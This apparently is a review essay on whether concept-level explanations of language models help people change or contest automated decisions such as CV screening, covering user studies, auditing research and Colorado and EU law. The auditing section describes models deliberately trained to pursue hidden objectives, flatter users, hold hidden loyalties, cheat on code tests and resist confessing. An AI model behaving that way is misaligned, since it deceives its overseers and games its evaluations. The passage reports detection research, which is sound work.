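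Access to a model's weights is not always enough to suppress a concept. Mu and Chen first had to train autoencoders on 200,000 clinical notes. Ustaomeroglu and Qu have published their features for Llama-3.1-8B, which saves other developers the search, but only for that model.

The person who notices a problem is therefore often not the one who can fix it. Orgad and colleagues suggest that explanations can help the two communicate, as when a doctor reports an unreliable explanation and so alerts an engineer to a fault. A recruiter might report that the model seems to count career breaks against applicants. The developer could then confirm the problem with paired CVs and choose the best repair.

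## What people and auditors manage to do with concept explanations

Researchers who test explanations on people measure whether people like an explanation, whether it helps them predict the model's output, or whether it helps them get a better result. Recourse and contesting depend on the result, which few studies measure.

### Liking an explanation and predicting an output

In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) built text classifiers that find their own concepts during training, and compared these concepts with those from three older methods. In one test, 42 people rated the concepts and picked out examples that didn't belong. In another, 24 people tried to predict the classifiers' outputs and rated their own confidence.

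| Explanation shown | Beer reviews: correct predictions | Beer reviews: confidence | News: correct predictions | News: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 4.52 | 70.8% | 4.44 |
| Concept-Shap | 83.3% | 4.22 | 78.3% | 3.80 |
| ProtoTEx | 95.0% | 4.28 | 78.3% | 4.23 |
| Cockatiel | 96.7% | 4.13 | 83.3% | 4.50 |
| New method (ECO-Concept) | 98.3% | 4.45 | 86.7% | 4.55 |

Every method improved people's predictions, but in six of the eight comparisons people were less confident than without an explanation. People's ratings of the concepts also did not always match how useful the explanations were. They rated ProtoTEx's concepts lowest on most tasks, yet its explanations of beer reviews were nearly as useful for prediction as the best ones.

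The improvement is only weak evidence that participants understood the classifier better, because they saw an explanation of the same output they had to predict. If an explanation highlights a review's words of praise, a reader can guess that the classifier labeled the review positive and still not know how it treats other reviews.

### Language models as simulated readers

Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, avoid this problem by removing the explanations before the test. They also replace the human readers with language models, mainly GPT-4o-mini. Each test has three stages:

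1. The simulated reader receives the task, such as working out people's professions from short biographies. It may also receive a list of the concepts that matter most for each profession.
2. It sees some biographies with the classifier's outputs, sometimes with the concepts behind each output.
3. It predicts the classifier's outputs for new biographies, without explanations.

The score is the share of predictions that match the classifier's outputs, including its mistakes. Poché and colleagues ran 24,560 versions of the test with GPT-4o-mini for about $7, far more than would be practical with people.

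Non-negative matrix factorisation, the best method of extracting concepts, did better than no explanation in 65% of comparisons, counting ties as half. Sparse autoencoders did better in 57%, while two other methods did worse than no explanation. Poché and colleagues also skipped the extraction and described the individual numbers in the activations with the same kind of word list. Matrix factorisation beat this in only 53% of comparisons and sparse autoencoders in 52%, so extracting concepts added little.

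The explanations clearly helped only when the researchers hid the class names, for example by calling surgeons "Class_0". When the names were visible, GPT-4o-mini apparently relied on what it already knew about surgeons. The test with visible names is closer to real use, because a recruiter always knows what "rejected" means.

Researchers can use simulated readers to test cheaply whether an explanation contains information that helps predict a model's behavior, and to choose which methods are worth testing on people. Three language models acting as readers ranked the methods similarly, but Poché and colleagues acknowledge that there is no proof people would rank them the same way.

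*Direct Preference Optimization for Adaptive Concept-based Explanations* (2025) offers some support for using simulated listeners in place of people. The researchers tuned descriptions of birds to help simulated listeners identify the species, and the tuned descriptions also helped 40 people who saw no pictures. But the researchers chose the five species by starting with those the simulated listeners identified best, so people and simulated listeners may agree less on harder species.

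A person can also predict a model's outputs without knowing how to change them. For example, a reader who has learned that a screening model favours leadership may predict most of its decisions correctly but not know whether another line about leadership would get a rejected applicant an interview.

### Correcting the model's concepts

People can both read and correct the concepts in a concept bottleneck model. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested this with 705 people in two randomised studies. In one, 363 people judged whether emails were fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure", and in the other, 342 people classified sparrows as one of two species, using concepts such as "striped chest".

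Each person judged ten items. By design, the model was right about eight of them (80%). The table shows how often people's final answers were correct.

| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and six concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and six concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

Seeing the model's concepts improved people's accuracy compared with no help, but neither study found a statistically significant improvement over seeing only the model's answer. More encouragingly, people who saw the concepts correctly judged 68% of the emails that the model got wrong, compared with 55% for people who saw only its answer. The statistical evidence is weak (p = 0.047), but the result matters because people have to notice that a decision is wrong before they can contest it.

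People changed wrong concept values more often than right ones, but they left most of the wrong values unchanged. They changed 33% of the wrong values and 5% of the right ones for the sparrows, and 22% and 9% for the emails. About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Answers were correct more often when people changed concepts for the sparrows (88%, against 79% when they changed nothing), but not for the emails (82% against 83%).

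Bogani and colleagues conclude that editable concepts can work better than a plain answer. Their conclusion depends on excluding participants who never edited anything, which raises accuracy in the sparrow task from 83% to 86%. The remaining participants may have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues reply that the same exclusion didn't help in the email study, but motivation may matter more in an unfamiliar task like the sparrow one.

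The two studies also suggest that concepts work best when the task is hard and the concepts are easy to recognise. But the studies differ in both respects, and one used text while the other used pictures, so they can't show which difference mattered. "Leadership" in a CV is probably more like "time pressure" in an email than a stripe on a bird, which makes the email results the better guide for a recruiter.

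In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) recorded whether each edit changed the model's output. Twelve people with expertise in dermatology diagnosed skin conditions from ten images each, and 104 other people played Blackjack with advice from a model. Only 14 of the 93 edits in the dermatology task changed the model's diagnosis, and 29 of the 243 edits in Blackjack changed its suggested move.

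The edits usually made the concepts more accurate, but the model's answers improved only in Blackjack, and only when the researchers had deliberately weakened the model. Furby and colleagues infer that the models weighted concepts differently from the people who corrected them. Many edits were also experiments, in which people moved a slider partway or put it back afterwards.

Blackjack players who edited concepts agreed with the model 87% of the time, compared with 77% for the comparison group, but they did not play significantly better. The explanations would have counted as a success if judged by how much people accepted the model's advice. With only 13 players in each group, the study could have missed a moderate benefit.

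Editing concepts has worked better in at least one system for text. Furby and colleagues describe an earlier document recommender whose users could edit the concepts behind its suggestions, which made the recommendations 20% to 47% more accurate than before the edits. The comparison doesn't show whether users could have done as well by, say, rewriting a search.

All these systems showed people few concepts. Bogani and colleagues used six, and Furby and colleagues used 22 for the skin images, in a scrollable list. Both cite a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues (2023), in which participants preferred to see no more than 32. The study measured preference, not how many concepts people can use. Still, a sparse autoencoder may have thousands of features, so someone has to decide which ones an overseer sees.

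### Changing what a chatbot assumes about its user

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, came closest to testing whether ordinary users can use a language model's concepts to change what it does. They trained probes to estimate a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B. A dashboard beside the chat showed the estimates, which users could change before asking for a new answer. Nineteen people used the system to get advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan.

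The controls did affect the answers. In a separate test with 30 questions for each attribute, GPT-4 matched two answers to their settings correctly at least 93% of the time. The controls used different directions from the ones that produced the displayed estimates, because the estimate directions steered answers less reliably. A user who corrected an estimate was therefore changing something closely related to it but not identical.

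Nearly half the participants found biased answers. When one participant set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot shortened the ten-day Maldives trip he had asked for to eight days. A woman thought her answers improved after she set her gender to male. The estimates were less accurate for women (59%) than for men (70%).

These discoveries could support a complaint, although steering alone can't show what influenced the original answer. The study didn't measure whether the advice improved. Participants said they wanted the controls (6.0 out of 7 on average), and five volunteered that they preferred them to writing prompts. But nobody compared the steered answers with those a user could get by typing "I'm a man" or "money is no problem". Most participants were students or researchers with a background in science or technology.

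Two newer studies compare such controls with prompting. In *DimSteer* (2026), 16 people revised texts with style sliders and with ordinary instructions, using the same model (Qwen3.5-4B). In *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026), 12 experienced users worked with adjustable preferences and with plain prompts. Both studies concern writing to the user's own taste, so a user who feels in control and likes the text has largely succeeded, whereas an applicant can feel just as much in control and still be rejected.

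Studies of tools for specialists also sometimes don't measure what users manage to do with the explanations. *ConceptViz* (2025) evaluated how well its tool helped 12 computer science students explore and understand sparse autoencoder features, and how easy the tool was to use.

### Advice that suits the person

Recourse researchers have studied how the form of advice matters, but mostly without testing the advice on people. Budde and colleagues propose asking applicants which features they can change, and how hard each change would be, before generating advice.

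To estimate the effect of such limits, Budde and colleagues simulated loan applicants who could each change between one and four features. A search that used the true causal equations and was restricted to plausible profiles found successful advice for 96% of applicants who could change all four. The share fell to 80% with three features, 54% with two and 22% with one. A faster method trained to generate advice found working advice for 84% of applicants who could change only one feature, but only 26% of the resulting profiles were plausible.

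Letting applicants rank the features they could change harmed the advice less, but the advice still sometimes included the changes they ranked as hardest. Ignoring personal limits can also hide unfairness between groups, because recourse may look equally easy for everyone even when some people can't carry it out.

These figures are based on invented preferences because Budde and colleagues had no representative data on what real applicants can change. They cite research in which people were more satisfied after ranking their preferences, but greater satisfaction isn't evidence that anyone got a loan.

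Instead of listing separate changes, advice can name one broad action, such as "take a job managing a team", that would change several features of a CV at once. Naggita (2026), in *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives*, compared the two kinds of advice and found that high-level advice led to more improvement, was easier to personalise and produced fairer outcomes. This comparison also used datasets rather than people. The thesis includes an experiment with people, but it is about how parents respond when children are aggressive towards robots and other home devices.

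Neither study shows whether people understand broad advice better or are more likely to follow it. An applicant whose CV was rejected may find a broad action easier to plan, but a specific one is easier to check against the model before she spends a year on it.

### Auditors searching for planted behaviour

Auditors often have to find a problem that nobody has described to them. Researchers test this with auditing games, in which one group trains a model to behave badly in some way and another group investigates the model without being told what the bad behavior is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave four teams a model that secretly pursued high scores from the reward models used in training, and three of the teams discovered this objective.

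Those three teams had the model's weights and training data, and could use sparse autoencoders. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its answers. The result therefore shows that greater access helps, but not how much the concepts contributed, because a team could also find clues by searching the training data. Four teams would be too few to settle that question anyway.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) made the exercise repeatable by replacing the human teams with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a hidden loyalty to Russia's interests, in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They made four models for each behaviour, varying how they planted it and how they trained the model not to confess. The agent investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation it made ten guesses,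 and it succeeded if any was right.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations. The best additional tools used another language model to write many varied prompts, for example to make the investigated model continue a plain text or write the user's next message. These tools raised success to between 52% and 58% without looking inside the investigated model. Sparse autoencoders helped little with any of the four types of model. Steering the investigated model towards honesty lowered success to 22.3%, because it often produced confessions to faults it didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

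Tools that read or changed activations helped the agent on the easiest type of model, where its success rate averaged 46.9% with these tools and 40.2% with chat alone. On the models trained most thoroughly not to confess, the tools made the agent slightly less successful.

Concepts helped a lot in some cases. One model was biased against AI regulation, and the agent noticed this in only one of 16 attempts with chat alone. Sparse autoencoder features about regulation and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy, and it then succeeded in eight. But with each of two of the prompting tools, it succeeded in 15 on the same model.

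In another case, the agent failed to use a good clue in the features. The model cheated on programming problems by writing answers that fitted only the test cases. The autoencoder identified features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. It also neglected useful tools, much as a third of Bogani and colleagues' participants never changed a concept. In two-thirds of the investigations where the basic text-completion tool was available, the agent never used it.

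These results probably depend on the investigator. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to use such tools better. A human specialist might have recognised the clue about programming. The planted behaviours came from narrow extra training, which may leave clearer traces inside a model than a fault that develops gradually.

Both exercises scored investigators only on their diagnosis. Nobody then had the successful investigators try to repair the model, so the exercises don't show whether those who used concepts would have repaired it better than those who used prompts.

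### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have measured whether people with a concept explanation get a better decision from a language model than people without one. Researchers could test this with the CV screener. Each participant would receive a rejected CV and a longer list of true facts about the applicant, and could rewrite the CV using only those facts. The researchers would assign participants at random to one of four groups:

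- One group learns only that the model rejected the CV.
- Another also receives a concept that the researchers have confirmed affects the decision.
- Another receives an equally plausible concept that has no effect, which would show whether any reason at all makes people revise more carefully.
- The last receives no explanation but can try several versions on the model, since this may be the simplest alternative.

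The main outcome would be the share of revised CVs that the model accepts. To test contesting, a second part would show participants a mix of correct and mistaken rejections and ask them to choose which to send for review. The researchers would count the mistakes participants caught and the correct decisions they challenged. In another version, recruiters could edit the prompt, and the researchers would score the edited prompt on new CVs so that a change that accepts everyone doesn't count as a success.

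The experiment would need many more participants than most experiments with language models have had so far. If 40% of participants succeeded without an explanation and each person revised one CV, researchers would need nearly 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50% with one. Chen and colleagues had 19 participants in total.

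## Whether concept explanations give grounds to contest a decision

Someone who recognises that a rejection was mistaken needs grounds to contest it and someone who is obliged to consider the complaint. An explanation can provide the grounds, but whether anyone has to consider the complaint depends on the law or the employer's own rules.

### Three grounds for a complaint

An applicant's age can be grounds for a complaint even though she can't change it. When the model reads text, she could also partly act on a fixed characteristic like this, by removing her graduation year from her CV. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, discuss a similar case, in which an African-American job-seeker changes their name so that employers take the CV seriously, and suggest that this may be justified when a system is blatantly unfair. Changing a name might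 get one person an interview, but the model would still reject others.

A person might contest a decision because the model used a forbidden factor such as age, relied on wrong data, or misapplied a legitimate standard.

Huang and Grote describe Aisha, whose bank denies her a mortgage because its records overstate her debt relative to her income. A counterfactual that stated the required ratio would expose the error, since she could work out that she already met it. But the bank can't know which counterfactual will reveal a random error, so showing her the record is easier and more reliable. When a language model assesses a job applicant's CV, the relevant record includes what the model took from it. If a concept-level explanation lists the applicant as never having managed anyone, she can point to the line about the eight people she managed.

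Huang and Grote also discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whose lawsuit concerned personality tests used in hiring. He needed to know that a better test score would have led to an interview. He also had to show that his condition had lowered the score and did not matter for the job. A counterfactual about race itself may not need these extra steps, because race is a forbidden factor.

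A forbidden factor can be grounds to contest a decision even if it wasn't the main reason for it. In another of Huang and Grote's examples, Kenji would have been hired with one more year of experience, and also if he had been white. They argue that he can rely on the fact about race even if the extra year of experience is the smaller change. An explanation that lists the three most influential concepts could therefore be faithful and still omit race, the concept he needs to contest the decision.

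Factors can also matter only in combination. A model that rejects a Black woman might also reject a white woman or a Black man with the same CV, but accept a white man. If each characteristic has one alternative value, testing every combination means testing three changes for two characteristics and 31 for five.

A language model's answers can vary randomly between runs, so one reversed answer proves little. The evidence would be much stronger if the model recommended an interview in 3 of 20 runs with the original CV and in 15 of 20 with only the age changed. The tester would have to make sure nothing else had changed, which the LIBERTy benchmark showed to be difficult.

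A decision can rest on **a wrongly applied standard**, where the facts are right and the concept is legitimate but the conclusion doesn't follow. In Huang and Grote's example, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan, and vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But he has thalassemia, which tends to come with too much iron. If he learns that his diet decided the prediction, he can rebut it, provided he knows enough medicine to see the mistake.

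The model might similarly disregard an applicant's experience of coordinating volunteers, although the employer counts this as leadership. The explanation "limited leadership experience" doesn't tell her whether the model missed this experience or gave it no weight. To contest the decision, she needs the employer's criteria and, ideally, a test in which "volunteers" is changed to "staff" and the rest of the CV stays the same.

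| Ground | Most useful evidence | What an unfaithful explanation could do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | The record, including what the model took from the CV | Make her correct an entry that had no effect |
| Forbidden factor | Repeated tests that change only this factor | Hide the factor behind a lawful reason |
| Wrongly applied standard | The employer's criteria and a test of the disputed point | Make her argue about a criterion that did not decide the case |

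### Who chooses the explanation

Many counterfactuals can be true of the same decision, and the employer normally chooses which one to disclose. It could tell Kenji about the extra year of experience and leave out his race. Huang and Grote call this kind of selection "explanation hacking". They argue that even an honest account of the primary reason is not enough, because a secondary reason may be the unlawful one.

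They propose letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model, with help from a caseworker who knows the law and the system. Behm, for example, might not have realised his condition was relevant to the personality test. For a language model, a query could be as simple as submitting an edited CV. This would also avoid much of the problem of unfaithful explanations, because the applicant would see how the model responds instead of reading an explanation of its response.

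Huang and Grote acknowledge that people could use the answers to reconstruct the model or infer private information, so the number of queries has to be small. They also acknowledge that caseworkers are expensive, and that people who are already privileged may be best able to use what they learn to game the system.

Some critics would therefore replace individual explanations with independent institutions that establish that models are safe, as happens with medicines. Huang and Grote reply that this removes the individual's agency. Their reply is strongest when a decision rests on wrong data or a misapplied standard, because the applicant often knows something no auditor does. It is weaker for discrimination, because an auditor with thousands of paired CVs is more likely to detect it than an applicant with ten queries.

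### Recourse as a lasting capability

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano give a broader reason to care about both changing and contesting decisions. They describe recourse as a "modally robust" good, meaning one that provides a benefit across many possible circumstances. They compare it to friendship, since a friend would still favour you if circumstances changed. By this standard, people who get one refusal reversed have recourse only if they could also get other unfavourable decisions reversed, and know that they could.

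This matters because a person's plans depend on one another. Someone may need a loan to buy a car, the car to reach a job, and the job to support a family. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano cite a New Jersey study in which 42% of people whose driving licences were suspended reported losing their jobs, and 45% of those could not find another.

Their concept of recourse includes both changing oneself to meet the requirements and "appeal", which means getting faulty data corrected. They propose a notice that would describe a profile that would have succeeded, list a contact for people who already fit it, and give others a deadline for making the changes. An applicant who already has the management experience described in the notice would know to appeal. But the notice would not help an applicant contest a decision based on a forbidden factor unless the employer chose to mention that factor.

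They also argue that relatives should be able to act for someone who can't act for themselves, such as a hospital patient whose insurer has labelled a treatment "non-routine". They warn against very burdensome advice, such as telling a would-be pilot to have risky eye surgery, because people who don't follow it may blame themselves.

In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) objects that research on recourse usually begins after the goal has been set, such as admission or a job. In one example, a student chooses computer science because AI makes the degree look valuable, even though AI is also reducing demand for junior programmers. Recourse could help the student get admitted but not decide whether the goal is worth pursuing. Ji calls this an "illusion of opting", in which people seem to make a meaningful choice while losing the ability to form, question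 and revise their goals.

Ji makes three demands of AI systems and the institutions that use them:

- Existential honesty means admitting that a prediction can't settle what a future will be worth to the person who lives it.
- Ecological rationality means fitting guidance to people's circumstances, including how much support they have and how well they could absorb a mistake.
- Counterfactual reparation means keeping records of the assumptions behind recommendations, and offering second chances when a recommended path fails.

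Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's argument contains a partial answer, because people can explore different goals more freely if they can recover from a refusal. Ji's objection also applies less to contesting a decision, since an applicant who disputes how a model recognises leadership is already questioning the standard. But the applicant may want to ask whether leadership should count at all. Huang and Grote treat that as a question about justifying the whole system, which an explanation of one decision can't answer.

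### Colorado's rights from January 2027

Colorado's governor signed a law on automated decisions on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). It covers hiring, education, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare and essential public services, with some exemptions, and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. California's rules on automated decisions take effect the same day, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026).

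The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* gives a rejected applicant three rights if a model materially influenced the decision:

- **Explanation.** Within 30 days, the employer must describe the decision and the model's role in plain language. It must also explain how to find out the model's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data used.
- **Correction.** She can have factually incorrect or materially inaccurate personal data corrected. This does not extend to opinions, predictions, scores or protected evaluations.
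- **Human review.** She can ask for a person to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, consider the available primary evidence and not simply defer to the model. They must also have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the output.

The Act doesn't explicitly require the employer to give the applicant reasons, but the Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (August 2026) would. The notice would have to accurately describe the principal reasons. "Credit score and length of employment" is specific enough, but a reference to the company's internal standards is not. If a reason is an inference, the notice must identify the inference and the data behind it. In the draft's example, an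 employer rejects someone because of their socioeconomic status, which its system inferred from their employment history and location.

An employer that can't accurately explain the principal reasons for a decision would not comply with Colorado's proposed rules. The law firm Fisher Phillips concludes in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* that employers could not use a hiring tool there if its vendor can't provide such reasons for individual outputs.

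These details may change. The state issued a revised draft in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that several provisions still went beyond the statute. EPIC, a privacy organisation, and two other groups asked for stronger rules. The attorney general must adopt the final rules by 1 January 2027, the day the Act takes effect.

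Applicants can't sue under the Act, because only the attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation if it can be fixed. The office has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt, according to Crenshaw. Applicants can still bring claims under existing discrimination law, and both the employer and the developer may be liable. But the new rights fall short of Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's standard, because an applicant can't count on anyone enforcing them in her case.

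The Act also exempts systems that only summarise information for a human reader and don't produce a score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. So if a model left the line about eight people out of its summary, the applicant might lose the interview and have none of these rights.

### Explanations under EU law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people contest certain decisions made solely by automated means, express their view and obtain human intervention. The Court of Justice clarified what people are entitled to know about such decisions in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025). After an automated credit check, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month.

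The Court held that Article 15 entitles people to an intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, but it may be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. The Court linked this right to the person's ability to contest the decision.

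If a company objects that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests of both sides. Colorado's Act lets the employer withhold trade secrets without this review, as long as it tells the applicant it has done so.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision isn't fully automated. It covers decisions an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including systems that filter job applications. If the decision significantly affects someone and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide such a right.

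The date when Article 86 starts to apply is open to dispute. The article is in Chapter IX, which applies from the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the Chapter III duties for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, but this doesn't by itself postpone Article 86. However, Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, is also in Chapter III. If the postponement covers Article 6, an employer could argue that its system won't legally be high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the systems listed in Annex III.

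On the better formal reading, the right therefore applies from the general date, but applicants can safely rely on it only from December 2027. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved is in Chapter III, so before then an applicant may not know that there is anything to ask about.

### Whether a concept-level account would satisfy these rights

"Limited leadership experience" would probably be specific enough under Colorado's draft rules, since it is about as specific as "length of employment". But a model has to infer leadership from the text, so the employer would also have to identify the data behind the inference. This would make the explanation much more useful for contesting the decision, because if the notice cited the applicant's job titles but not the line about eight people, she could see what the model might have missed.

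Her right to correction would cover a false statement that she had never managed anyone, but probably not the judgement that her leadership experience was limited, because that is an evaluation. She would have to challenge that judgement through human review.

A concept effect measured by editing the CV is close to the example the Court gave under the GDPR. An employer could report that the model recommended an interview when the CV showed two years of managing a team. A list of active sparse autoencoder features would probably fail, as a formula would, because most applicants couldn't understand it. Under the Court's example, the employer could still choose which change to report, although the applicant could argue that a selective explanation defeats the purpose of helping her contest the decision.

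Article 86 concerns the decision as well as the system. If a recruiter followed the model's recommendation, the concepts behind that recommendation might cover most of the main elements of the decision. But even a perfect account of the model would leave out any reasons the recruiter had of their own.

An unfaithful explanation should fail under both Colorado's draft rules, which require accuracy, and the Court's ruling, which requires the principles "actually applied". Given the evidence on faithfulness, employers have little reason to assume that a model's stated reasons meet these standards. But applicants would find a violation hard to notice. The stated reasons in Karvonen and Marks's hiring study never mentioned race or gender, so an applicant who received similar ones would see nothing in them to suggest discrimination.

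Human review can correct some of these mistakes. A reviewer who reads the CV can see that the applicant managed eight people, even if the explanation cites the wrong concept. But the reviewer can't tell from one CV whether the model would have treated a younger applicant differently, and a false explanation may lead them to check the wrong thing.

An employer that uses edited CVs to test its reasons before sending them would also need to keep records of those tests, including the prompt. The Colorado Act requires employers to keep compliance records for at least three years. It gives version identifiers and changelogs as examples of these records but doesn't mention prompts.

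### What auditors and regulators can do with a finding

An outside auditor may find a problem that no applicant could see, but often can't make anyone fix it. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six staff of the nonprofit evaluator METR access similar to an employee's, as it described in *An update on independent evaluators*. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

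OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). The four organizations each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements provide access and publicity, but evaluators still depend on the company to fix the problems they find. The limits could particularly affect findings about a model's internal concepts. If an evaluator found that a "leadership" feature also carried information about age, the company might consider the details needed to reproduce the result confidential. A delay could also hurt applicants who have limited time to bring a claim. An evaluator whose agreed scope is cybersecurity, for example, might never examine hiring.

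The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). It can act on a finding without the developer's agreement. But these powers concern model providers' obligations and don't let the Commission overturn an employer's decision about one applicant. She would have to turn to the employer, a court or a national authority.

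Responsibility is also divided when an employer buys a hiring application built on another company's language model. Colorado's draft rules would require the application's builder to obtain the model developer's documentation, as far as possible, and pass it on. Developers should also include instructions, where appropriate, for determining the primary factors behind an individual output. The attorney general could then compare an employer's stated reasons with the factors those instructions identify. For the first year, the legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 to implement the Act, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.
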